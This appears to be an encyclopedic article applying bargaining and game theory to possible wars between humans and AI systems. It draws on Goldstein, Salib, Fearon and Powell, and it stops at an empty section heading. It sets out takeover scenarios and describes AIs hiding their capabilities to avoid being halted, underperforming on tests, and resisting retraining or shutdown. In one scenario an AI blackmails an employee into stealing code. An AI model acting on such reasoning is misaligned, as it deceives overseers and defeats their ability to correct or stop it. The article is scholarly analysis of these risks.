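# War between humans and human-like machines, civil war over them, and mutual extermination

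## What is meant by human–machine war, civil war and mutual extermination

Human–machine war is large-scale, sustained violence between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which each side pursues its own ends. Discussions of it usually also cover civil war among humans over the machines, and mutual extermination, a conflict that destroys both humanity and the machines. None of the three has happened. Writers had imagined all of them by 1920, but scholars have only recently begun applying the theory of war to them.

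The machines at issue are quasi-human, meaning that they reason, plan and pursue goals enough like people do to act as a party to a conflict. A guided missile does not qualify, because it has no goals of its own. Quasi-human machines need not be conscious or have bodies. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein looks for three features in a possible enemy: goals that conflict with humanity's, strategic reasoning (the ability to anticipate others' decisions and plan around them), and roughly human-level power.

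Much of the literature discusses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, stress that the term describes what a system can do and implies nothing about consciousness. On their account, an AGI is at least as smart as a person and at least as able to carry out complex plans over long periods. This category only partly overlaps with "quasi-human machine". A narrower system that planned well and controlled a fleet of drones could be a dangerous opponent. An AGI whose preferences matched humanity's perfectly would have nothing to fight about, and conflict disappears under that condition in the bargaining model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026).

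### Human–machine war

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early call for humans to wage such a war. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared on 13 June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied the theory of evolution to watches and steam engines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. They would probably live well, since the machines would need people to feed and repair them. Butler still ended by demanding an immediate "war to the death" against every machine. The tone is playful, but the reasoning is that of preventive war, which a side starts because it expects to be weaker later.

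In Goldstein's modern scenario, AI systems first go on strike against the companies that employ them. They pool money through digital currencies, then pay for forces to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs, and those forces grow until they can hold off a small state. In another version, AI systems that a state keeps in something like slavery fight a guerrilla campaign against it, and if the state is weak, they may end up with a state of their own. The machine side could be one very capable system, a swarm of identical copies, or a union or corporation of different systems, and it would not need a government. The two sides would fight over scarce resources, such as computing power, and over who decides whether the machines keep running.

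Goldstein counts as war any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal, and sets no minimum death toll. In practice, classifying a conflict as a human–machine war depends mostly on whether the violence outlasts a single incident and whether the machine side is pursuing goals that no human commander gave it. An army that sends autonomous drones to bomb a city is fighting an ordinary war with new weapons.

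### Civil war over the machines

Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned advanced machinery. Some five hundred years before the narrator arrives, a book arguing that machines might develop consciousness set off a revolution. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists", both human, fought for many years over what machines might become, and the war is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won, wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the treatises on mechanics, but they had fought with the best weapons available, and the war had produced several new ones.

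The war that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted is also fought over whether to build such machines. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman (2025) imagine a war over who commands them. In their scenario, robotics companies learn to use their own robots for mining, manufacturing and defense, and employees grow more loyal to their company than to their country. One company destroys foreign spy drones over its site and then, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. Its own government sends in law enforcement, and the company responds with a covert cyberattack. The government traces the attack and responds with military force, and robotics companies around the world take up arms against their governments. Critch and Tsimerman call the result a "global civil war". It ends when one cornered company releases a lethal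 pathogen and withholds the vaccine as a bargaining chip, but fails to reach a deal.

Researchers commonly define a civil war as fighting between organised forces inside one state that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Arson at a data centre falls far short of that, and so would a long run of unconnected attacks. Goldstein also uses "civil war" for an uprising of AI systems within a state. That belongs under human–machine war because the opposing sides are machines and people; "civil war" here means humans against humans.

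### Mutual extermination

The classic version is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. A factory sells artificial workers of flesh and skin to employers and, increasingly, to armies. The Robots organise, declare humanity their enemy and order one another to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and go back to work. The factory's besieged managers have only one thing to trade for safe passage, the manuscript that explains how to make Robots. They agree to offer it, but the general manager's wife, Helena, had burned both copies that morning. She hoped to shut the factory down because people had stopped having children.

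The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. By the epilogue they have discovered that they cannot make more of themselves. One of them tells Alquist that eight million Robots have died within a year and that none will be left in twenty years. In the last scene two Robots fall in love and Alquist calls them Adam and Eve, suggesting that Robots may survive after all. Paul Selver's English translation toned this ending down considerably and merged two Robot characters into one, according to Seton Hill University's online introduction, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

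Čapek's plot depends on machines still needing people, a point Butler had already made. Without humanity, Butler wrote, they would be "as badly off or even worse" than people without animals. An AI side that wiped out humanity before it could run its own mines, chip factories and power stations would soon die out too. If it could already run them, only humanity would be gone. The two sides could also destroy each other with weapons. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig expects AGI to bring a period of mutual vulnerability, in which humanity and the machines could each eliminate the other. Mutual extermination would have happened once no people survived and no remaining machine could repair or replace itself.

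### Accidents, misuse and one-sided takeover

AI could kill enormous numbers of people without a human–machine war, a civil war or mutual extermination. Critch and Tsimerman sort the possibilities by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself.

In the accidental scenario, robots gradually become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they replace farmland, and most people starve. Some humans protest violently and the machines quickly kill them, but there is never a contest between two sides. In the scenario of criminal misuse, a group that wants humanity dead rehearses its attack in simulated worlds with AI assistants and then carries it out. The group uses AI as a tool, and the conflict is between some humans and everyone else. In the scenario for states, rival countries program drone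 fleets to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line. One retaliation sets off another, and the result is a worldwide war between states, not between humans and machines.

A one-sided takeover is harder to separate from human–machine war, because the machines in a takeover do have hostile aims. The difference is how strong they are relative to humans. Goldstein leaves out systems dramatically stronger than humanity, arguing that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. The stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that people speculating about whether a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could disarm a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The term "war" therefore fits only cases where the machines are strong enough to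 resist but weak enough to lose something by fighting.

A real conflict might shift from one category to another. In Critch and Tsimerman's last scenario, a social-media AI, fearing that it will be switched off, bribes and frightens an employee into stealing an AGI's source code. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of humans accepts them as a government, but most do not. The two camps fight a global war, which the machines' allies win with AGI help. Later the machines build an economy that needs no people and kill the survivors. The scenario begins as an attempted takeover, becomes a war among humans with machines on one side, and ends with the extermination of humanity but not of the machines.

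### Why machines might have something to fight about

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, suggested in the early 1950s that people should eventually expect machines to take control, as they do in *Erewhon*. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Even if humans could save themselves by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing added, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Whether he meant this seriously is disputed. Oxford University Press (2018) published an argument on its blog that Turing was making fun of such fears, since he cited *Erewhon*, a satirical novel, and compared the danger to being superseded by the pig or the rat.

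Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a serious warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines could cause disaster without malice. A factory told to maximise its output of bottles might make so many unsaleable ones that it bankrupted its owner before anyone noticed. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might achieve a winning score while the country was destroyed. Because machines act faster than people can follow, the operator might not know in time that they needed stopping. Wiener also argued that people want machines to be both intelligent and subservient, as slaveholders wanted their slaves to be, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

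Researchers now call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what humans want. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour, and the systems pick up goals indirectly. Goldstein describes two ways this can go wrong. The reward may fail to capture what the developers meant, as with Wiener's bottles. Or the system may learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. Microsoft trained its Twitter chatbot Tay to be sociable, but it quickly began producing racist and sexist posts.

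Instrumental convergence is the argument for why an AI could become an enemy rather than just a rude chatbot. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually help to have more money, computing power and freedom of action, and to stay switched on. Salib and Goldstein add that a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, so it has good reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. The AI has good reason to resist, because either would stop it from reaching its goal. Resistance then gives the company, and perhaps the government, grounds for harsher measures.

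This argument about incentives is weaker for some machines than for others. A system that can finish its task in an hour gains little from stockpiling computers or from continuing to run afterwards. The argument applies fully to systems that plan far ahead, have goals that depend on results in the distant future, and have a fair chance of not being stopped. Experiments are needed to find out how far existing systems behave this way.

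### AI in December 2026

Today's AI systems meet much of the definition of a quasi-human machine. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they also work in large teams. Some of the skills behind strategic reasoning appeared years ago. Goldstein cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did better than humans on most tests of theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and want. AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, and those companies have stronger unreleased models. The systems fall short of the definition on independence, because they run on hardware that people own, power and maintain, and because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, they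 are legally the property of the companies that create them.

### The kinds of evidence

No such war has taken place, so the case for each danger rests on indirect evidence. Formal theory, chiefly bargaining models and game theory, can identify the conditions under which two rational sides would fight even though both would do better to settle, but not whether those conditions will hold. History shows how people have behaved in arms races, slave revolts and campaigns against machinery, though the other side was never a machine. Researchers also put current AI systems into simulated wars or threaten them with shutdown to test whether they escalate or resist, at least in a laboratory. The violence that people have already committed over AI is some evidence of how close a civil war is. Researchers use feasibility studies and scenarios to examine whether a war could kill everyone, and surveys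 to record how likely experts think that is.

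## Bargaining theory: why humans and machines might fight rather than settle

Conflicting goals alone do not explain a war. Humans and machines could want the same computing power, or disagree about who controls an off-switch, and still settle, as most human rivals do. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some deal should leave both better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon argued that any theory of war between rational opponents has to explain what kept them from finding such a deal or trusting it.

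In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. If they fight, the fact that each expected to gain doesn't explain why they fought, because such a split was worth more to both. The absence of a police force to stop them doesn't explain it either.

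Fearon found two convincing explanations for why two sides might fight rather than settle. Each side may know things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and have reasons to lie about them. Or there may be a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but one cannot trust the other to keep it. Goldstein argues that both obstacles to a settlement would be unusually large between humans and AI systems, and that a war between them would be unusually hard to limit.

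### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, contest a pot of resources of size 1. A would win a war with probability p, the war would destroy a share d of the pot, and the winner would take the rest. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A on average and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will keep at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will give A at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares between those two limits make up the bargaining range.

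If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. A accepts 0.4 or more, B lets A have up to 0.6, and any division in between beats fighting for both. (Goldstein's article gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is B's payoff from war. In this example it would leave a single possible deal.)

The upper limit can also be written as p(1 − d) + d, the form the political scientist Robert Powell uses in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The range is therefore exactly d wide, where d is the share that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Changing p moves the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. In this model the balance of power determines who gets what, and an unequal balance is no reason to fight.

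The result assumes that the two sides agree on p, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide what is at stake into small shares. Some disputes between humans and machines look indivisible, such as who ultimately decides whether an AI system keeps running. Fearon thought indivisibility a possible but rare cause of war, since rivals can usually add money or other concessions to compensate the side that gives way. Powell argues that it is a commitment problem rather than a separate cause. The two sides could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots with the same odds that a war would give them, but they would have to trust the loser to accept the result.

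### Misjudging who would win

The range can vanish if the sides disagree about p. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at h and the AIs put theirs at m. Humans then demand at least h(1 − d) and the AIs at least m(1 − d), so no deal exists if (h + m)(1 − d) is greater than 1. If each side puts its own chance at 0.7 and war would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, the demands add up to 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, more than there is to share. Milder overconfidence would leave room for a deal, since the demands would total only 0.96 if each side put its chance at 0.6. A deal would also be possible at 0.7 each if war destroyed 30 per cent of the pot.

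Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war between humans and machines would be hard to predict. Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, often multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of military victory. The two sides might fight over information or control of parts of the internet, where people have little experience of fighting. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm machines. Nobody has fought such a war before, whereas human rivals have often fought over the same ground. People also poorly understand how trained AI systems work. These systems can behave in surprising ways in conditions that developers haven't tested, and they may make decisions far faster than people do.

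Two sides that are uncertain who would win may still agree on the odds. Both might say fifty-fifty and divide the pot equally. Goldstein recognises this and adds reasons why their estimates would diverge. Humans and AIs may analyse the same data differently. Many people assume that machines will never be more than docile servants, and a leader who thinks so will in effect put humanity's chance of victory at 1. Each side may also bluff, with more effect than usual because so little is known about AI capabilities.

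Fearon would count only the bluffing as a fully rational cause of war. On his strict definition, rational opponents with the same evidence reach the same estimate of their chances, so a lasting disagreement requires private information and a reason not to share it. The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Russians might have offered more if they had known what the Japanese knew. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

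An AI system may have even more reason to hide its strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models humans who would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, every highly capable AI in the model hides its ability, including those that share human goals, because all of them value continuing to operate. Humans then can't infer hostility from concealment or weakness from a reassuring test result. An AI that understates its strength also makes humans more confident of winning a fight while its own confidence stays the same, which makes it less likely that any deal would be acceptable to both sides.

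Because the doubt here is about strength, a peaceful settlement is harder to guarantee. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish secrets about how much a side minds fighting from secrets about how well it would fight. If only the first kind exists, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to military strength, and both sides will accept it. With secrets of the second kind, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side won't settle without a large share, and a weak side will claim to be strong if that is enough to get one. Claiming strength must therefore carry some risk of war, to deter the weak side from bluffing.

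Better technology might narrow this gap. People can test a copy of an AI system, which they can't do with an enemy army. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that artificial agents may bring new information gaps and new ways of closing them. It also warns that general progress in AI may not prevent bargaining failures, because they come from strategic incentives, and a more capable negotiator still has reasons to bluff.

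Misjudgement explains why wars start better than why they continue. Powell notes that opponents usually know each other's strength and tactics well after a few years of fighting, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. A human–machine war that began with a mistake about strength should become easier to settle as the fighting exposed the mistake. If it continued anyway, a more likely reason would be that neither side trusted the other to keep a deal.

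### Growing power and promises that nobody can keep

If AI systems keep improving faster than humans, a deal that reflects today's balance of power will not suit the machines later. This situation produces preventive war, the kind Butler called for in his letter. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish it from pre-emptive war, which a side starts because it fears an immediate attack.

In a two-round example, humans and AIs divide a pot of 1 now and another pot of 1 later. A war now would destroy a fifth of each pot, and the winner would take the rest of both. Humans would win with probability 0.7 if they fought now, but only 0.1 if they fought later. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to them. If they keep the peace, the AIs can offer them at most the whole first pot. In the second round, the AIs need to offer only what humans could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.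 Peace is worth at most 1.08 to humans, so they attack.

Both sides would have preferred a fair and lasting deal to war. If humans took 0.6 of each pot, they would end up with 1.2 and the AIs with 0.8, whereas war now is worth only 0.48 to the AIs. But by the second round the AIs could expect 0.72 from a war, so they would have no reason to settle for the promised 0.4, and humans can work this out in advance. Nobody in the example has misjudged anything or wants war for its own sake.

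The result depends on who makes the offers. The figure of 0.08 follows from the assumption in Fearon's model that the rising side makes a final offer, which the other side can only accept or fight over. If humans could make the final offer instead, they could hold out for 0.28, the most that the AIs would concede to avoid a war. Peace would then be worth up to 1.28 to humans, and they would not attack. Over a longer future, they would attack regardless of who makes the offers. With three rounds, and the same shift in power after the first, war now is worth 1.68 to humans, while peace is worth at most 1 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 1.56.

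Powell showed that, if both sides care enough about the future, war follows when the shift in the chance of winning from one round to the next, multiplied by (1 − d), is larger than d, the share of the pot that war destroys. In the example, the shift is 0.6 and d is 0.2, so the condition is easily met (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). With the same d, any drop of more than 0.25 in a single round is enough. A fall of 0.6 spread over three equal steps would not meet the condition, because each step gives only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The danger is therefore a large shift that happens faster than the two sides can renegotiate.

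Goldstein expects AI to gain power for three reasons, of which the first, scaling laws, supports the argument least. Under these laws, language models become predictably more accurate as developers use more data and computing power. This smooth improvement gives the sides time to adjust their terms, although a steady rise in accuracy need not mean a steady rise in military strength. Emergent capabilities, which appear suddenly as models grow, fit Powell's condition much better. So does recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and each gain speeds up the next.

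Humans could have this motive without expecting extermination. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Goldstein adds that the rising side may see the attack coming and strike first.

Because humans build their rival, they could stop building it, an option that a declining state usually lacks. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI before it happens, and they do so if the later bargain would leave them with less than they have now. Halting may waste gains that both sides could have shared, as war does, but it need not kill anyone. Halting avoids a war only if the machines are still too weak or too few to resist.

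A binding promise by the AIs would make both war and halting unnecessary. The same model suggests making such commitments early, while humans still have leverage, but any commitment would have to bind AIs that might later outwit the people enforcing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for the United States if it wants to convince other states that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. A sacrifice made today to show good faith may look trivial beside what the country could gain by breaking its word later. Rivals may also doubt that its good intentions would last once it had such power. Both doubts would apply to an AI system, the second perhaps more strongly, since retraining can change a system's goals.

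Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The Winter War followed. Goldstein sees the same problem in an off-switch, since AIs that accept one become weaker in every later dispute. He also sees it in a right for AIs to improve themselves, and he thinks there is no obvious compromise, because allowing even limited improvement would shift power to some degree.

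This seems too pessimistic about self-improvement. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as small concessions produce only small changes in strength. War requires a concession that abruptly changes each side's chance of winning. In Powell's version, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the pot that war destroys, so if war destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 0.25. Humans could in principle let machines improve themselves in small, inspected steps and renegotiate after each one. An off-switch is harder to divide, because one that works on every system changes the odds all at once.

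### Why a limited war would be hard to keep limited

Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would go once it began. Human enemies often hold back by sparing cities, leaving some weapons unused or confining the fighting to one region. Goldstein models the choice of whether to hold back as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they cooperate, but each takes a risk by cooperating because the other may not. The table lists the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second.

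| | AIs fight a total war | AIs fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the AIs hold back, humans get 0.4 by holding back too and 0.3 by fighting without limits. If the AIs fight without limits, humans get 0.1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. The AIs face the same choice. Mutual restraint and total war are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. A side can expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to hold back too.

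The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s how enemies can form such expectations without an agreement. They rely on focal points, which are obvious lines or rules that each side expects the other to notice. If two people must separately name the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline is a focal point. Both sides recognise it as a place to stop, whereas an army that halted halfway across an island would invite another push. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons works the same way. Schelling called such limits "conventional stopping places" and thought it important that they apply to both sides, so that an enemy who crosses one can expect a reply in kind.

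Many of the limits on war between humans would have no equivalent in a war with machines. An army spares enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but if any AI system can switch from office work to fighting, there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return. AIs may also have no cities or farmland to protect, and their data centres may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people nearby. Distance normally weakens an attacker, which helps to keep states on different continents at peace, but it does not protect anyone from software. Biological weapons could devastate humans without harming machines. Tit for tat, the strategy of treating opponents as they have treated you, requires the two sides to agree on what counts as the same treatment.

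Fearon doubts that games of this form cause wars. He argues that if two sides both prefer peace and need only to coordinate, they should be able to talk and choose peace. His remark concerns the decision to attack, but it also applies to limits during a war if the enemies can still communicate and each can tell whether the other is complying. The objection weakens Goldstein's argument but does not refute it, because talk alone would not give the two sides a rule that both found easy to recognise.

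The machines would also have more to lose than his list suggests, because they would need chip factories, power stations and cooling systems, all at fixed locations that could be attacked. Each side might spare power stations, since people need them too. But the first human–machine war would begin without customs of its own, and customs usually make such limits obvious.

### Goldstein's remedies and their difficulties

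To reduce information failures, Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, especially those that would matter in a war. War games could help, as could interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI systems. He also proposes designing AIs to weigh evidence more as humans do, so that the two sides would arrive at similar forecasts. But measurement is most valuable when a capable system has the most to gain by failing the test. For example, a rule that stopped any AI above a certain score would give every AI near that score a reason to do badly. The AIs would also need an accurate view of human strength, and armies are reluctant to reveal their weaknesses.

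To address power shifts, he proposes limits on the growth of AI capabilities, including a ban on AI systems that improve AI systems. Powell's condition suggests that slowing growth might be enough, provided that no single jump is too large and the terms of the settlement are adjusted as power shifts. The AIs might even agree to limits. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its own new strength, since that removes its rival's reason to attack. But someone has to enforce the limits, because companies and states that compete to build the strongest systems have reasons to cheat, and a hidden breakthrough would bring back the sudden shift that the limits were supposed to prevent.

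Goldstein would create focal points by making the two sides more alike. Developers could separate civilian AIs clearly from military ones, or give AIs physical bodies, so that both sides feared the same weapons. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing price lists for destruction. Such a list might match each human city to a computing cluster, so that the AIs would know which cluster they would lose if they destroyed that city. Most ambitiously, humans could give the AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war would be about its borders.

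Giving the AIs a territory would set a recognisable line, but it would also transfer power to them, as Finland refused to do for its rival. The AIs could build factories and defences there, and humans would have to judge in advance how much stronger the AIs would become. The border would not separate them from humans as a coastline would, because a program can have copies on both sides. A list of penalties that includes losing a cluster deters the AIs only if they value that cluster, and a system that keeps copies elsewhere may not.

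Goldstein's political remedy is to let AIs take part in democracy, either as citizens of existing states or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. The finding comes entirely from human states. One common explanation for it is that voters bear the costs of war and restrain their leaders, and it is unclear what would play that part for voters who can be restored from a backup. Citizenship also raises the question of who counts as one voter when a system can run as a million copies. If each copy had a vote, the AIs could change the balance of power by duplicating themselves. (He also favours legal rights that would let AIs trade with humans, which would raise the value of peace.)

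Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they would find it hard to organise against humanity. Yet most of his other remedies require an organised AI side that can defend a border, accept a limit or be held responsible for breaking a promise.

### One AI side, rational opponents and roughly equal power

Goldstein treats the AIs as a single party, even if they are many different systems. Divisions among them would make a war harder for them to fight. Schelling pointed out that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. Divisions would also make peace harder to keep, because nobody could sign for all the machines.

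Even AIs that honoured a deal might not stay in the majority. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than those that leave some to humans, and only sanctions stop them. If cooperative AIs leave humans 30 per cent of their resources and monitors catch half of the selfish ones, the penalty must take at least 60 per cent of what a selfish AI holds to prevent the selfish ones from taking over. When the monitors are themselves AIs, enforcement weakens as the selfish variants spread among them.

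Humanity is not a single party either. Goldstein mentions that leaders might make scapegoats of AIs that had taken people's jobs, and start a war to distract the public. Powell's model of rival factions within a state shows how such motives could block a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. In the earlier case, each side has an even chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of the pot, and the AIs would concede up to 0.6 of it. Suppose the government keeps 90 per cent of the country's share while in office and gets 10 per cent if it loses office. It has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office in peacetime and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. The government would then prefer peace only if the country got at least about 0.66 of the pot, and the AIs would rather fight than offer that much.

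Goldstein calls his analysis a worst case because it assumes rationality and still finds a risk of war when both sides play their best strategy. But one of his main reasons to expect misjudgement, that people will dismiss machines as docile, depends on humans being less than rational. Fearon's reading of history suggests that such errors matter. Leaders who reasoned well about hidden strength would lower their estimate of their chances of victory whenever an opponent refused to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so during a crisis.

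The model assumes that both sides dislike gambling, but a perfectly rational AI might not. A system whose goal required nearly everything in dispute would gain little from half of it and might prefer an even chance of getting it all. Drawing lots would still be better for both sides than war, as it is when the thing in dispute can't be divided, but few people would stake humanity's share on a draw or trust the loser to accept the result.

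The balance of power between humans and AIs affects what each side would get from a deal more than whether a deal is possible. Suppose the AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 2 per cent of what the two sides are dividing. They would demand at least 93.1 per cent of the original total, and humans would concede up to 95.1 per cent. Peace is still possible, but humans would get only about 5 to 7 per cent. The main point of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* is that a bargain guarantees humans only what they would have if bargaining failed, which may be much less than they had before AI existed.

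In that model, AIs that care nothing for people leave them as well off as before only if humans have enough leverage. Leverage is the share of the AIs' output that depends on human help, plus the share that humans could destroy in a conflict. If people needed 30 per cent of all resources to live as they had before, and these two shares were 20 and 5 per cent, such AIs would not accept any deal that gave people that much.

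Goldstein argues that rapid growth in the machines' power makes preventive war attractive, but that growth would also carry them beyond the roughly human-level power his argument assumes. Humans and AIs might be near equals only briefly, and humans who expected that period to end would have the strongest reason to attack, or to stop building AIs, while it lasted.

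## Game models of striking first, and whether rights, trade or shared values prevent it

Humans and AIs could have reason to attack each other even if neither side expected the balance of power to shift. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives both sides such a reason, and that letting AIs own property and make contracts could remove it. Their argument depends on AIs continuing to gain from trade with people, which other models of the problem give reason to doubt.

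### Why each side attacks under present law

An AI system is legally the property of the company that made it, so the company may copy, alter or delete it, and the courts and police will back the company against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein call this a "state of nature" because the AI has no legal protection. In their model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Anything humans do that stops an AI from pursuing its goals counts as an attack, including retraining it or switching it off to make way for a newer version. AIs attack humans by permanently disabling or destroying them. The table lists the humans' payoff first.

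| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs do not attack, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other side does, and the AIs face the same choice. So both attack and get 1000 each, although both would have got 3000 by not attacking, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side has to fear the other for this to happen, since each would attack even if it were certain that the other would not.

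Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on assuming that the winner takes everything that survives, that attacking works much better than defending, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Different assumptions produce different games. If a side that did not fight back still kept 1500, it would do better to stay passive, and each side would want to attack only if the other was going to be passive. If a lone attack brought 2500 instead of 5000, neither side would attack an opponent it trusted not to attack, as in Goldstein's game of limited war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that games of both kinds are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their table is therefore better read as a hard test for remedies than as a forecast.

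Treating humanity as one player also hides who bears the risk. A company that replaces a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, but the AI could retaliate against everyone it expects to side with the company. Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an AGI would emerge in an economy that already relied on AI. In its model of moderate integration, AIs manage supply chains and energy grids while people still control the power plants and data centres. Humans now do better by leaving peaceful AIs alone (a payoff of 3500) than by attacking them (3000). But the AIs get 4000 by attacking passive humans and 3500 by ignoring them, and they also do better by attacking if humans attack. Humans can predict this, so both sides still attack.

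The result changes if the AIs also need people to maintain and expand their data centres. Attacking alone then brings the AIs 3000, or humans 2000, while peace brings each side 4000, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. Mutual attack, which brings each side 500, is also stable. These numbers are as invented as the originals, but they show a way out of the dilemma that needs no new law. They also show that human goodwill is not enough if the AIs still gain by attacking.

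### Why a right not to be shut down would fail

An obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without good reason. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer of 1500 from humans to the AI. In the original table, humans who attack a passive AI get 5000 and the AI gets nothing. Under the new right, humans must keep the AI running but can still make it work almost entirely for them, so they get 3500 and an AI that obeys gets 1500. The AI does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would get it 1000, and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3000.

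This peace depends on humans treating AIs badly. If humans became kinder and let the AIs pursue their own goals, the AIs could get a payoff of 5000 by attacking humans.

Whether the right can keep the peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The transfer has to be more than 1000, or the AI will rebel, and it has to leave humans with more than 3000, or they will stop exploiting the AI and expose themselves to attack. If a lone attack is worth 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. If it is worth 3999, no transfer works, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With the other payoffs unchanged, the right can keep the peace only if a lone attack is worth more than 4000, the value of peace plus the value of mutual attack.

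The AIs would also have to believe that the right would last. Everything it gives them is taken from humans, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expected the AIs to grow stronger. This is the same commitment problem as before. An AI that foresaw repeal would face the same incentives as in the original game.

### How contracts, property and tort claims change the payoffs

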